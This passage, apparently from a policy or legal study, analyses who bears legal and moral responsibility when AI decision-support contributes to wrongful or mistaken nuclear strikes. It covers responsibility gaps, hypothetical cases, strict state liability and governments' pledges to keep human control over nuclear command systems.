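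The system's design made it harder to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The large screens in the command room did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small display and work out the change themselves. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens. The crew had called the aircraft repeatedly by radio, but mostly on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

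Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. The inquiry recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, decided against it. The Navy court-martialled nobody, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. The 1996 settlement with Iran left state responsibility undecided.

Some of the victims' families sued the US government and the companies that had built Aegis. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the claims. It held that US law does not allow people to sue the government over harm from its combat operations, and that this protection extends to the suppliers. A company that sold a faulty warning classifier could try the same defence in an American court.

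The case is weak authority for the view that haste excuses a mistake, because no court ruled on whether Rogers's mistake was reasonable. The Navy investigated itself and concentrated on the last few minutes. The *Vincennes* had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, as Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged in 1992. If the ship had stayed farther away, the crew would probably have had more time and less reason to expect an attack.

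American captains in the Gulf also had a recent reason to shoot early. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy reprimanded the captain for failing to defend the ship. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes a similar pressure on people who work with AI. Operators can blame the machine if they follow the software, but may take the blame themselves if they override it and the result is bad.

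Rogers had a stronger case for acting quickly than many nuclear leaders would have. If the aircraft had been an attacking fighter, he could have lost the ship and its crew by waiting. A state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can wait to confirm a suspected attack and still retaliate.

### Tracing fault to earlier choices

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame the driver for drinking before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. The Rome Statute uses the same idea in its rule on intoxication. People too drunk to control their conduct have a defence, unless they got drunk voluntarily and knew, or disregarded the risk, that they were likely to commit a crime.

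In a nuclear case, the earlier choice might be to rely on launch on warning, to deploy a classifier without proper tests, or to prepare only large strike options. A president who then has six minutes, an unreliable alarm and a list of devastating options may have no good way to decide. According to the tracing argument, the people who created this situation cannot use it as an excuse.

The tribunal's remark about a commander's "own dereliction" supports this argument, as does the rule that a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. Nasu does not discuss nuclear launches, but his view of the duties in the law of armed conflict also supports it. He describes them as prospective, meaning that states must prepare to obey them through legislation, instructions, training, and command and control. A government that leaves all its legal checks to the final minutes has not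 prepared properly.

The time available affects what counts as "feasible". The British definition refers to circumstances "at the time", which a government might read as the few minutes before the launch. But Article 57 applies to those who "plan or decide" on an attack, and planners work months or years ahead. No court has decided how to reconcile the two periods in a nuclear case. The most sensible reading is to judge each check by the time available to the people who could have made it.

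| Question | Who could answer it, and when | Does the president's deadline excuse a failure to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fixed target a military objective? | Planners, months ahead | No, unless something changed at the last minute |
| How many civilians would each option kill? | Planners, months ahead, with updates for wind and population movements | Only for the latest updates |
| How often does the warning software raise false alarms? | Engineers, before anyone relies on it | No |
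| Is this particular alarm real? | Warning officers, within minutes | Yes, for checks that would take too long |

One weakness of tracing, noted by the philosopher Manuel Vargas, is that people often could not have foreseen where an earlier choice would lead. This excuse is weak for a government with nuclear weapons, because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are public knowledge. It is stronger for an engineer who made a small change to a sensor program without knowing that a launch decision might depend on it.

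The other weakness of tracing is that different people may make the earlier and later choices. The driver who drank is also the driver who crashes, but a president may inherit a launch policy from predecessors. Tracing therefore works better against the state, which continues to exist when governments change. To blame the president as well, we would have to show that the president knew about the danger and had a real opportunity to reduce it.

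A court could not convict an official of attacking civilians merely for having chosen a dangerous launch policy years earlier. Prosecutors would still have to prove the intent or knowledge that the crime requires.

### Inherent and induced shortages of time

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time shortage for people who work with military AI. An inherent shortage comes from the situation itself. Their example is nuclear early warning, where a missile usually arrives within 30 minutes. An induced shortage comes from how an organisation chooses to work, and their example is Israel's reported use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza.

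They rely on reports by the magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, which quoted anonymous Israeli sources. Those sources said AI had raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source said officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military has disputed this account and says analysts examine each target independently.

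If the reports are accurate, no enemy action caused the 20-second checks. The commanders could have hired more analysts or approved fewer targets. They should not be able to argue that longer checks were not feasible, because any force could then escape its duties by setting a higher quota.

The shortage of time in nuclear warning is less clearly inherent than Amoroso and colleagues suggest. The missile's flight time is inherent, but the president has to decide before the warhead lands only if the state's policy is to launch on warning. For a country that can rely on its submarines to retaliate after an attack, much of the shortage is therefore induced. A leader who may be killed in the attack has a more genuine deadline, but the state can reduce that problem by arranging in advance for someone else to take over.

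AI can add to the induced part of the time shortage. Amoroso and colleagues argue that verifying a machine's output may use up the time the machine saves, especially if officers have to understand its reasoning. This is less of a problem if a separate radar can confirm or contradict an alarm, because officers can compare the two results without understanding the software. But if a government installs fast software and then removes the second check to save more time, it has created the shortage itself.

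### The reply from deterrence

Defenders of launch on warning can accept that the deadline is partly a choice and still deny that anyone was at fault. Like Correll, they argue that being ready to launch the silo missiles quickly helps deter an attack. Dill and Sagan write in *Law, Ethics, and Nuclear Weapons* that many strategists fear legal and ethical limits weaken deterrence. On this view, a government that gave its president more time would put its people in greater danger.

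Whether this argument succeeds depends on how vulnerable the country's other weapons are. A small nuclear power that keeps all its weapons at a few known sites could lose them in one attack. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos but more than twice as many warheads on submarines, most of which are normally at sea, so it would have much more difficulty showing that it had no safer choice.

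The argument must also include the wars that the policy might start. As an invented example, suppose launch on warning reduces the chance of an enemy attack by one in 5,000 a year. Suppose also that a false alarm reaches the president once every ten years, and that the president believes one such alarm in 100 and launches. The chance of a mistaken launch would then be one in 1,000 a year, five times the risk the policy removes. If the president believed only one false alarm in 10,000, the policy would remove 20 times as much risk as it added. The two risks would be equal if the president believed one in 500.

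Nobody knows the real figures, so neither side can prove its case with this calculation. But it does show that a government that relies on deterrence has a special reason to test its warning software, because its justification for the short deadline depends on false alarms being rare and on people recognising those that occur. Deterrence also does not explain why a government skipped tests it could have completed in peacetime, or prepared no option that would spare the enemy's cities.

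### Who deserves blame?

Devitt (2022) sets out the usual conditions for moral blame. People are blameworthy only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to make their own decision. Those who were misinformed are not to blame, unless their own actions kept them from learning the truth. The first condition concerns knowledge and the other two concern control, and a short deadline can reduce both.

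Philosophers also distinguish an excuse from a justification. A justified act was right, whereas an excused act was wrong but the person does not deserve blame for it. A nuclear strike in response to an attack that never happened would be wrong given the facts. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, would add that it might still be right relative to the leader's evidence. Even then, the people killed would have done nothing to lose their protection, and the leader's sincerity would not reduce what the attacking state owed them.

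Warning officers have the best claim to an excuse. Devitt worries that armed forces will put conscientious people in "untenable decision-making environments" and then blame them for the results. Her example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, and the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

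The driver was careless, but Uber had created a job in which people were likely to stop paying attention. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces describe many civilian deaths as accidents even though their own rules and procedures made them predictable. If an officer had 30 seconds to judge an alarm and no second sensor to consult, most of the blame for a wrong answer would belong to the people who designed the procedure.

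A president has more control than an officer. Even six minutes are enough to decide not to launch. A hunter who cannot tell whether a shape in the bushes is a deer or a person must not shoot, even if waiting might let a deer escape. By the same reasoning, a leader who has had no time to establish that a strike is justified should wait.

The comparison is imperfect because the hunter who waits loses only a deer. A leader who waits may lose missiles that could have destroyed some of the enemy's remaining weapons, and has a duty to protect the country's people. If waiting would leave the country defenceless, a mistaken launch at military targets may deserve sympathy more than blame. The excuse is much weaker if enough submarines would survive to retaliate the next day.

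Lack of time also cannot excuse a choice that would have been wrong even if the warning had been true. The president has only minutes to decide whether the alarm is real, but any leader of a nuclear state can consider for years whether it is acceptable to burn a city full of people who did not order the attack. In research that the Lieber Institute summarises, Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale argue that people deserve blame when they fail to show their victims proper moral regard. A president who never asked how many civilians each option would kill has shown those civilians very little regard.

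A leader may therefore deserve blame for preparing badly, even with no real chance to deliberate at the end. Suppose two presidents both skip every nuclear exercise and ignore a report that the warning software is unreliable. One gets a false alarm and launches, and the other never gets one. Philosophers who reject moral luck think the two are equally blameworthy, since only chance separates them. Others think the first is also to blame for the deaths the launch caused. On either view, both were at fault before any alarm sounded.

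Dill and Sagan recall that some philosophers in the 1980s thought it could be right to threaten nuclear retaliation, because the threat made war less likely, but wrong to carry it out. If those philosophers were correct, a president could be blameless for preparing the strike but blameworthy for ordering it. The need for deterrence would then excuse the short deadline for deciding, but not the order to strike. Critics replied that a credible threat requires constant readiness to carry it out, which may itself make nuclear use more likely.

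Sometimes a leader may deserve blame neither for a wrong decision nor for the policy that left so little time to make it. For example, a vice president might take over after the president's sudden death, get an apparently confirmed warning of attack an hour later, and order a strike on remote silos because every adviser says that the country will otherwise lose its only means of defence. The new president did not choose the launch policy, had no chance to change it, and picked the option that would kill the fewest civilians. If the warning proves false, the strike was still a terrible wrong, but blaming the new president for it would be unfair.

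## Does AI assistance leave wrongs for which nobody answers?

The case of the vice president who takes over and launches on a false warning may be a responsibility gap, a serious wrong for which no one can fairly or lawfully be held responsible. Many philosophers and lawyers fear that AI will make such gaps common. Their argument was first about machines that act on their own, and it changes a good deal when the machine only gives advice.

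### The argument about autonomous machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means they must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through a manual that explains what the machine will do. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house down while using a candle normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

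A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this scheme. Engineers cannot tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve. Neither the maker nor the user can predict the machine's behaviour, so Matthias concludes that neither has enough control to be responsible. He thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

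The weak point is the inference from unpredictability to lack of control. An owner who lets a vicious dog run loose is responsible if it bites someone, even though nobody could predict when it would. Matthias partly accepts this, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and he argues as follows:

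1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if we typically cannot hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the machine's limits, or if it has learned to make choices they could not foresee.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose the target itself.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
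5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result.

Sparrow's claim about the commander is the easiest to dispute. He agrees that an officer who fires inaccurate artillery is responsible for the stray shells, and he thinks the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery. More advanced machines, he argues, would be more like child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be responsible for those choices. But most of us blame the adults who send children into battle for what the children do there.

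Sparrow's principle also applies to nuclear weapons that involve no AI. He suggests that when people use weapons of mass destruction, nobody takes responsibility for deciding who lives and who dies. This seems hasty, because a president who orders a strike expecting 250,000 civilian deaths is responsible for those deaths, even without having chosen the individual victims.

### From weapons to advice

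A leader who gets advice from software still decides whether to launch, so it is hard to argue that nobody was in control. *AI In The Line Of Fire* describes a fictional system called Prometheus, which advises a president to fire a small nuclear weapon as a demonstration. It estimates a 73.7% chance of deterring the enemy and a 14.2% risk of escalation. The article asks whether the operator, the developers or the AI itself should bear responsibility for advice that leads to escalation. If the president follows the advice and a wider war breaks out, the president is fairly clearly responsible, having knowingly accepted a risk of about one in seven.

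The answer is harder if the true risk was 60% and nobody could have known it, because the president then had control but lacked knowledge. Sparrow raises the same problem with fighter pilots who rely on an AI display that labels other aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold a pilot responsible if the label is wrong, and leaves the question open.

Leaders have always relied on facts they could not check themselves. If an intelligence analyst carelessly marks a school as a barracks, the president may have an excuse, but the analyst does not. If software makes the same mistake, there may be no careless person in the analyst's place. AI advice therefore creates a new gap in responsibility only if a human doing the same job would have been at fault, nobody was at fault in building, testing or choosing the software, and nobody who relied on it had good reason to doubt it. These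 conditions are difficult to meet together, because software that makes mistakes a competent analyst would avoid has usually not been tested properly.

Continued learning also matters less for nuclear advice, because before deployment a state can stop the software from learning further and test that exact version. Its engineers may still be unable to explain a particular output, but they can measure how often its outputs are wrong, at least for events common enough to test.

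Matthias denies that a human check always solves the problem. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist to verify the result. A president with six minutes to decide is in a similar position, because the experts exist but there is no time to consult them. The designers of the cancer software chose to accept more false alarms so that it would miss fewer tumours. Engineers may well make the same choice for missile warnings, although a president who launches on a false alarm cannot correct the error later, unlike a patient who gets a second opinion.

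*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* notes that responsibility may be harder to apportion for a joint decision by a human and a machine than for a human's decision to deploy a fully autonomous weapon. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon makes one clear choice that a court can examine. If a president launches after considering a machine's estimate, the views of three advisers and an intelligence report, it may be impossible to tell whether the estimate affected the decision.

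### Four different problems

"Nobody answers for it" can describe at least four situations, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes everyone takes reasonable care and the result is still terrible, so nobody is culpable. This happens without AI too. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) gives the example of a soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot with only a few civilians nearby. If dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight, the soldier has committed no war crime.

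**Culpability is divided among too many people.** Suppose one engineer leaves a rare type of sensor fault out of the tests, a manager shortens the trial, a procurement officer skips an annex, an instructor tells the crews that the system is "99% accurate", and a duty officer checks an alarm for 20 seconds instead of 40. Each lapse might merit only a reprimand, but together they lead to a nuclear strike. Criminal law cannot combine five people's carelessness into one intentional crime, but a court judging the state can consider all the lapses together.

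Wrongs for which nobody answers are an old problem in air strikes. Bo (2025) quotes research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan describing how an officer who estimates casualties can blame pressure from the commander, while the commander can blame the estimate. AI adds people to the process, including some who label data or write code years before the strike.

Heller replies that having more people involved can make it easier to find a culprit. He imagines an autonomous weapon that kills policemen because it misidentifies their uniforms as military. The officer who activated it did not know about this flaw, but the programmer did, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. The programmer is certainly to blame, but a conviction is doubtful because the programmer lacked the purpose that the ICC requires of an aider, and it is hard to say whose crime the programmer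 aided if the officer made an honest mistake.

**It may be impossible to prove who is culpable.** The evidence could be secret, as nuclear files were long before AI, or too technical for a court to interpret. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) adds that if a system has changed since the attack, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time.

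But prosecutors often need to know what the general had read about a model's error rate rather than why the model made a mistake, and test reports and emails can show this. Software may even improve the evidence, because a log can record what appeared on a screen and when, while people on a call may later disagree about what was said. However, a nuclear exchange may destroy the computers, and even if they survive, the log helps only if the state keeps it with a copy of the software version and lets investigators see both.

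**No court can act.** Even when the evidence is clear and the culprit is known, there may be no trial because the state has not accepted any court's jurisdiction or because immunity protects the leader. AI does not cause this problem, and a perfectly transparent warning system would not let the ICC try an American or Chinese president.

All four problems therefore exist without AI. AI could plausibly make the second and third worse, but it does not change the fourth. Its effect on cases where nobody is culpable depends on whether the software makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

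### Four hypothetical cases

The figures in these cases are invented, and everyone acts honestly unless the table says otherwise.

- **False attack.** Software reports 40 incoming missiles. A second display agrees, but only because it runs the same software. The president launches at remote missile silos, and it turns out that there was no attack.
- **Deaths underestimated.** Software predicts that a strike on a missile base will kill 2,000 civilians. It has missed a camp of displaced people, and 50,000 die.
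- **Better option missing.** Planning software ranks options by their chance of destroying the target and shows the president the top three. Each would kill about 5,000 civilians. A conventional missile with almost the same chance of success would have killed 50.
- **Correct warning ignored.** Software reports that 20,000 displaced people have moved close to a target. A general who has seen it make mistakes dismisses the report without checking, and does not mention it to the president. The strike kills most of them.

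No court has decided a case like these, so the results below apply the general rules by extrapolation.

| | False attack | Deaths underestimated | Better option missing | Correct warning ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Probably responsible for an unlawful use of force, even if the mistake was reasonable | Responsible if it was unreasonable to trust the estimate or staff skipped feasible checks; otherwise probably not | Probably responsible, because planners could have found the conventional option | Probably responsible, because its forces had the information and did not check it |
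| Leader | Probably no crime, after a sincere belief in the attack; to blame if they knew the software was unreliable | No crime without knowledge that the harm would be clearly excessive; to blame if they brushed aside doubts about the estimate | Probably no crime, unless they knew the harm was clearly excessive; to blame if they never asked for alternatives | No crime, because nobody told them; little blame, unless they discouraged bad news |
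| Adviser | No crime in repeating an honest alarm; to blame if they knew the displays shared software and kept quiet | No crime in passing on an estimate they believed; to blame if they should have checked it | Crime unlikely; to blame if they knew of the conventional option and did not mention it | The general is the most to blame, but probably not guilty at the ICC if the disbelief was sincere |
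| Crew | No crime and little blame, because they could not see the evidence | The same | The same | The same, unless the report reached them |
| Developer | No crime without a criminal purpose; to blame if they hid failed tests | No crime without such a purpose; to blame if they knew the model missed temporary camps and did not disclose it | No crime without such a purpose; less to blame than whoever told them to rank options only by destruction | Not to blame, unless the display made the warning hard to notice |

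The gap is widest in the case of the underestimated deaths. If the state tested the estimator well and the staff made every feasible check, 50,000 people could die without any person or state having broken the law. In the case of the false attack, by contrast, the launch is unlawful on the strict view of self-defence even if the mistake was reasonable.

The missing option leaves a gap in responsibility that AI did not create. States have a duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm, but the Rome Statute does not list a breach of that duty as a crime. The president would be in the same legal position if a tired colonel, rather than an AI system, had left the conventional missile off the list.

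It is clearest who is at fault when officers ignore a correct warning, because the record shows what the software reported and who dismissed it. Amoroso and colleagues describe pressure on operators to follow the software even when they doubt it, and the ease of assigning blame in these cases could add to that pressure.

### Are human mistakes any different?

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes cause deaths for which no human is criminally responsible. He argues that this does not justify banning them, because human soldiers also make honest mistakes. A soldier who mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does a bomber whose bombs drift in an unexpected wind. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In his view, a gap in criminal responsibility counts against a new weapon only if it is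 larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers.

A larger responsibility gap could mean a higher share of wrongful strikes with no culprit, or a higher number of them. Suppose that soldiers without AI carry out 100 wrongful strikes in a war, and investigators find a culprit for 60. With AI there are 40 wrongful strikes, and investigators find a culprit for ten. The share with no culprit rises from 40% to 75%, while the number falls from 40 to 30. Heller treats the objection as mainly about consequences, so he should prefer the AI. Someone who thinks each victim's family is owed an answer could object to the higher share, but would have to justify 60 more wrongful strikes to the families of those killed in them.

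Bo objects that we should not accept the existing gap as inevitable, because calling something a "mistake" can hide failures in the way armed forces choose targets. She also thinks it is misleading to compare humans with machines when armed forces increasingly combine them. If software suggests a target and an analyst approves it in 20 seconds, an error cannot be attributed to either alone. Without good figures on how often people get targeting wrong, there is also little to compare the machine with.

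Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that anyone who rejects the comparison altogether must be willing to reject a weapon even if it would kill fewer civilians. He says psychologists have studied human error well enough to make a comparison possible, and that the state must prove its weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He also argues that machines can train in far more situations than people can, and that no exercise can reproduce a soldier's fear of death.

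Heller's argument is stronger on the principle. It would be odd to refuse a safer system because its rare errors leave nobody to punish. But Bo is right that decision-support systems should be assessed by comparing people who use the software with people who don't.

There are too few real cases to make either comparison for nuclear decisions yet. A classifier can train on a million simulated attacks, but all of them may share the same wrong assumption about how an enemy would begin. If the state had to prove that its software is at least as good as its officers, as Heller proposes for weapons, it could probably do so for estimating blast damage but not for recognising a mass attack.

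### Software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close the responsibility gap by adapting existing law. They would treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate", so that commanders answer for it roughly as they answer for their troops. The duty to train subordinates would become a duty to design and test the system properly. The duty to prevent crimes would require commanders to monitor the system and override it when necessary. After a violation, investigators would examine the system's records and punish the responsible humans.

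This approach is attractive mainly because it would extend the lower "should have known" standard for military commanders to software errors. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, since each controls part of what the system does.

They also propose treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator", with humans as its accessories. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted as an accessory in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had given the attackers weapons and other help without taking part in the killing. By analogy, an officer who knowingly uses an unreliable targeting system could be an accessory to the crimes that result.

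The proposal suits repeated use better than a single nuclear launch, because repeated use shows a commander how often a system is wrong, and a president has no such record of nuclear strikes to learn from. Scharf and Bazzy cite press reports that Israel's Lavender system marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and was wrong about 10% of the time. A commander who knows that error rate and keeps approving names after a few seconds' thought can hardly claim to be surprised by the errors.

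There are also serious legal objections. Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which software can't do because it has no intent. Bo cites Alessandra Spadaro's article *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. A developer who delivered the software two years earlier also has no effective control over how officers use it. Katanga's conviction doesn't solve these problems, because he contributed to a group of people who meant to commit crimes, and officers who honestly believe a false alarm have no such intent.

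Treating software as a subordinate would also make it a war crime for a general to carelessly trust a program's underestimate of civilian deaths, even though a general who carelessly makes the same underestimate without software commits no war crime at present. It is hard to see why using a computer should turn the same carelessness into a crime. If negligence that kills thousands deserves punishment, states could make it a crime whether or not a machine was involved. Some already punish part of it under military law. For example, an American officer can face a court martial for negligent dereliction of duty.

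Of the four cases, the proposal would mainly affect the one with underestimated deaths, where a general who should have known about the estimator's flaws might be convicted. It would not help in the false attack case, because firing at missile silos is not normally a war crime, whether a person or an AI chose them.

AI can easily get too much attention in questions of accountability, as one of Scharf and Bazzy's examples shows. In late 2023 Israel used an AI tool that analysed intercepted calls to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strike that followed killed him and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy say this illustrates how AI complicates accountability, but by their account commanders approved the strike despite warnings from people in the Israeli military that it would destroy several apartment buildings. A court could judge that decision without knowing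 how the software worked.

### Making the state pay without fault

Another response is to make the state pay, whether or not anyone is guilty. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) points out that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof calls for "war torts" that would make states liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, even if it is not a crime. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which led courts to develop modern tort law.

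Crootof (2022) goes further in a second article with the same main title, arguing that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap" because nobody is liable for civilian harm that is lawful and unintended. She concludes that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the attack was lawful.

This would make the state answer for the underestimated deaths. Survivors would have to show that the state's weapon harmed them, but not who was careless or why the software missed the camp. Having to pay for every error would also give the state a reason to test its estimator.

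Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, expects a rule of this kind to upset the existing balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. A defender could place missiles beside a village and leave the attacker to compensate the victims. Courts could reduce the payment in such cases, as they can when an injured state has contributed to its own loss, but they would then have to decide who was at fault after all.

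The payments might also be too small to change a large state's behaviour. At the rates of the Iran Air settlement, a state would pay between $7.5 billion and $15 billion for 50,000 deaths, which is less than 2% of annual US military spending. And strict liability doesn't help survivors who have no court where they can bring a claim.

Other proposals also shift responsibility away from individuals. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) suggests that if states field systems that act outside a predetermined framework, it might be fairer to treat them like organs of the state. That would add little in the four cases, since soldiers and officials carried out the strikes and their conduct already counts as the state's. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, which concerns lethal autonomous weapons, calls for a way to impute accountability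 to someone when the ordinary methods fail. This is reasonable if "accountability" means a duty to explain and compensate, but it would be unjust to impute guilt this way.

Money also doesn't give the families everything Sparrow thinks they are owed. They would still want to know why their relatives died, so a state that pays without admitting fault should have to publish what went wrong.

### Accidents without a culprit

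Sometimes nobody is to blame. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We don't blame the technician, and the public bears the cost. A government that punished someone for every disaster would sometimes punish the innocent.

But some events that seem like accidents are foreseeable over a longer period. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years on average, and the state uses it for 30 years. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 95%. The date of the alarm may be bad luck, and the officer on duty that day could not have known it was coming. But the government could be almost certain that one would come during those 30 years, and it had decades to decide how its officers should respond.

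A similar point applies to Heller's honest soldier, since Heller himself says that an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance. The more often a state excuses the same kind of error as an accident, the weaker the excuse becomes.

An inquiry into a nuclear strike should examine how the AI system was tested and bought, the procedures, the launch policy and the final minutes before it concludes that nobody was to blame. Some strikes would probably still have no culprit. Victims should be compensated in those cases too, because they need help just as much when nobody was at fault.

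### Blaming the nearest person

A government under pressure to name a culprit may choose the wrong one. Bo cites research on aviation by Madeleine Clare Elish, who found that as automated systems took over more of the flying, people still held pilots responsible for the flight. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the people who chose it.

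Sparrow thought armed forces could always close the gap in responsibility by declaring that the officer who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for whatever it does, but that this would be unfair to officers who had no control over it. Assigning responsibility in advance is fair only if the person also gets the information, time and authority to prevent the harm.

In a nuclear launch, the most likely scapegoat is the warning officer who confirmed the alarm. The officer is easy to identify, low in rank and made a specific decision that turned out to be wrong. If the government blames the officer, it doesn't have to explain why two displays ran the same software or why the president had six minutes. Scharf and Bazzy make the same point about the analysts who approved Lavender's suggestions. Punishing only the analysts would leave in place the procedures that allowed such brief checks.

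Fear of unfair blame can also make later decisions worse. An officer who expects blame for missing an attack will forward doubtful alarms, and one who expects blame for a false alarm may withhold a real one.

An officer who makes the right decision can still be inconvenient for his superiors. Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a false alarm from the Soviet warning system in 1983, but his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the operations log. Petrov later said that they could not reward him without punishing the people who had built the system.

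## Would a duty of human control settle who is responsible?

Governments that worry about AI in nuclear forces usually propose requiring a human to decide whether to launch. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control, and the UN General Assembly has demanded it. Investigators can question a person, and a court can sometimes try one. But a president can approve a launch without the information, time or freedom that would make it fair to blame them.

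### What have states promised?

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop". Britain, France and the United States made a joint commitment the same year in a paper for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a shorter statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. A month later, Congress declared in the US defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

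The broadest text is resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Commitment | What humans are to control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Every action critical to informing and executing the president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Government policy, which a later president can replace |
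| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Political statement |
| China and the United States, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| US defence act for 2025 | The carrying out of the president's decision | US law, but a statement of policy without penalties |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | NC3 systems, including those that contain AI | Not legally binding |

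These differences matter if software does everything from reading the satellite data to recommending a strike, and the president then approves the strike. That counts as human control under the wording Biden and Xi agreed on. The British and French wording is stricter because it also covers actions "critical" to informing the decision, and a warning of attack surely informs it. But each government judges for itself which actions are critical.

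Resolution 80/23 covers the systems as well as the decision. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, although it does not define control or oversight. Switzerland voted for the text but objected that it neglected what is distinctive about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript from the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

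The United States has been wary of asking other states to endorse its own formula. It included the formula in a February 2023 draft declaration on military AI for other states to endorse, but dropped it from the version it issued that November.

### Why did no nuclear-armed state vote for the resolution?

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico had proposed, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed states, and the other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The reasons in the table come from *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), in which Mennesson and Harjani found explanations for six of the nine nuclear-armed states.

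| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasoning of the other nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run their systems and disclose information |
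| India | Abstained | None reported |

The Western objection is accurate. The resolution's preamble mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as helping to verify that a state has destroyed its weapons. Some states without nuclear weapons agreed that this was one-sided. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

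But a missing sentence about benefits is a weak reason for three governments to vote against a principle they had already accepted. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding resolution to create expectations about their conduct. The scope of the demand may also have mattered, since a government willing to promise that a human will decide may not want the Assembly to judge its warning software. Egypt, which supported the resolution, complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-weapon states, and that they had rejected it anyway.

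A better-known American complaint, about "centralized control over a critical technology", concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had voted for a similar resolution the year before.

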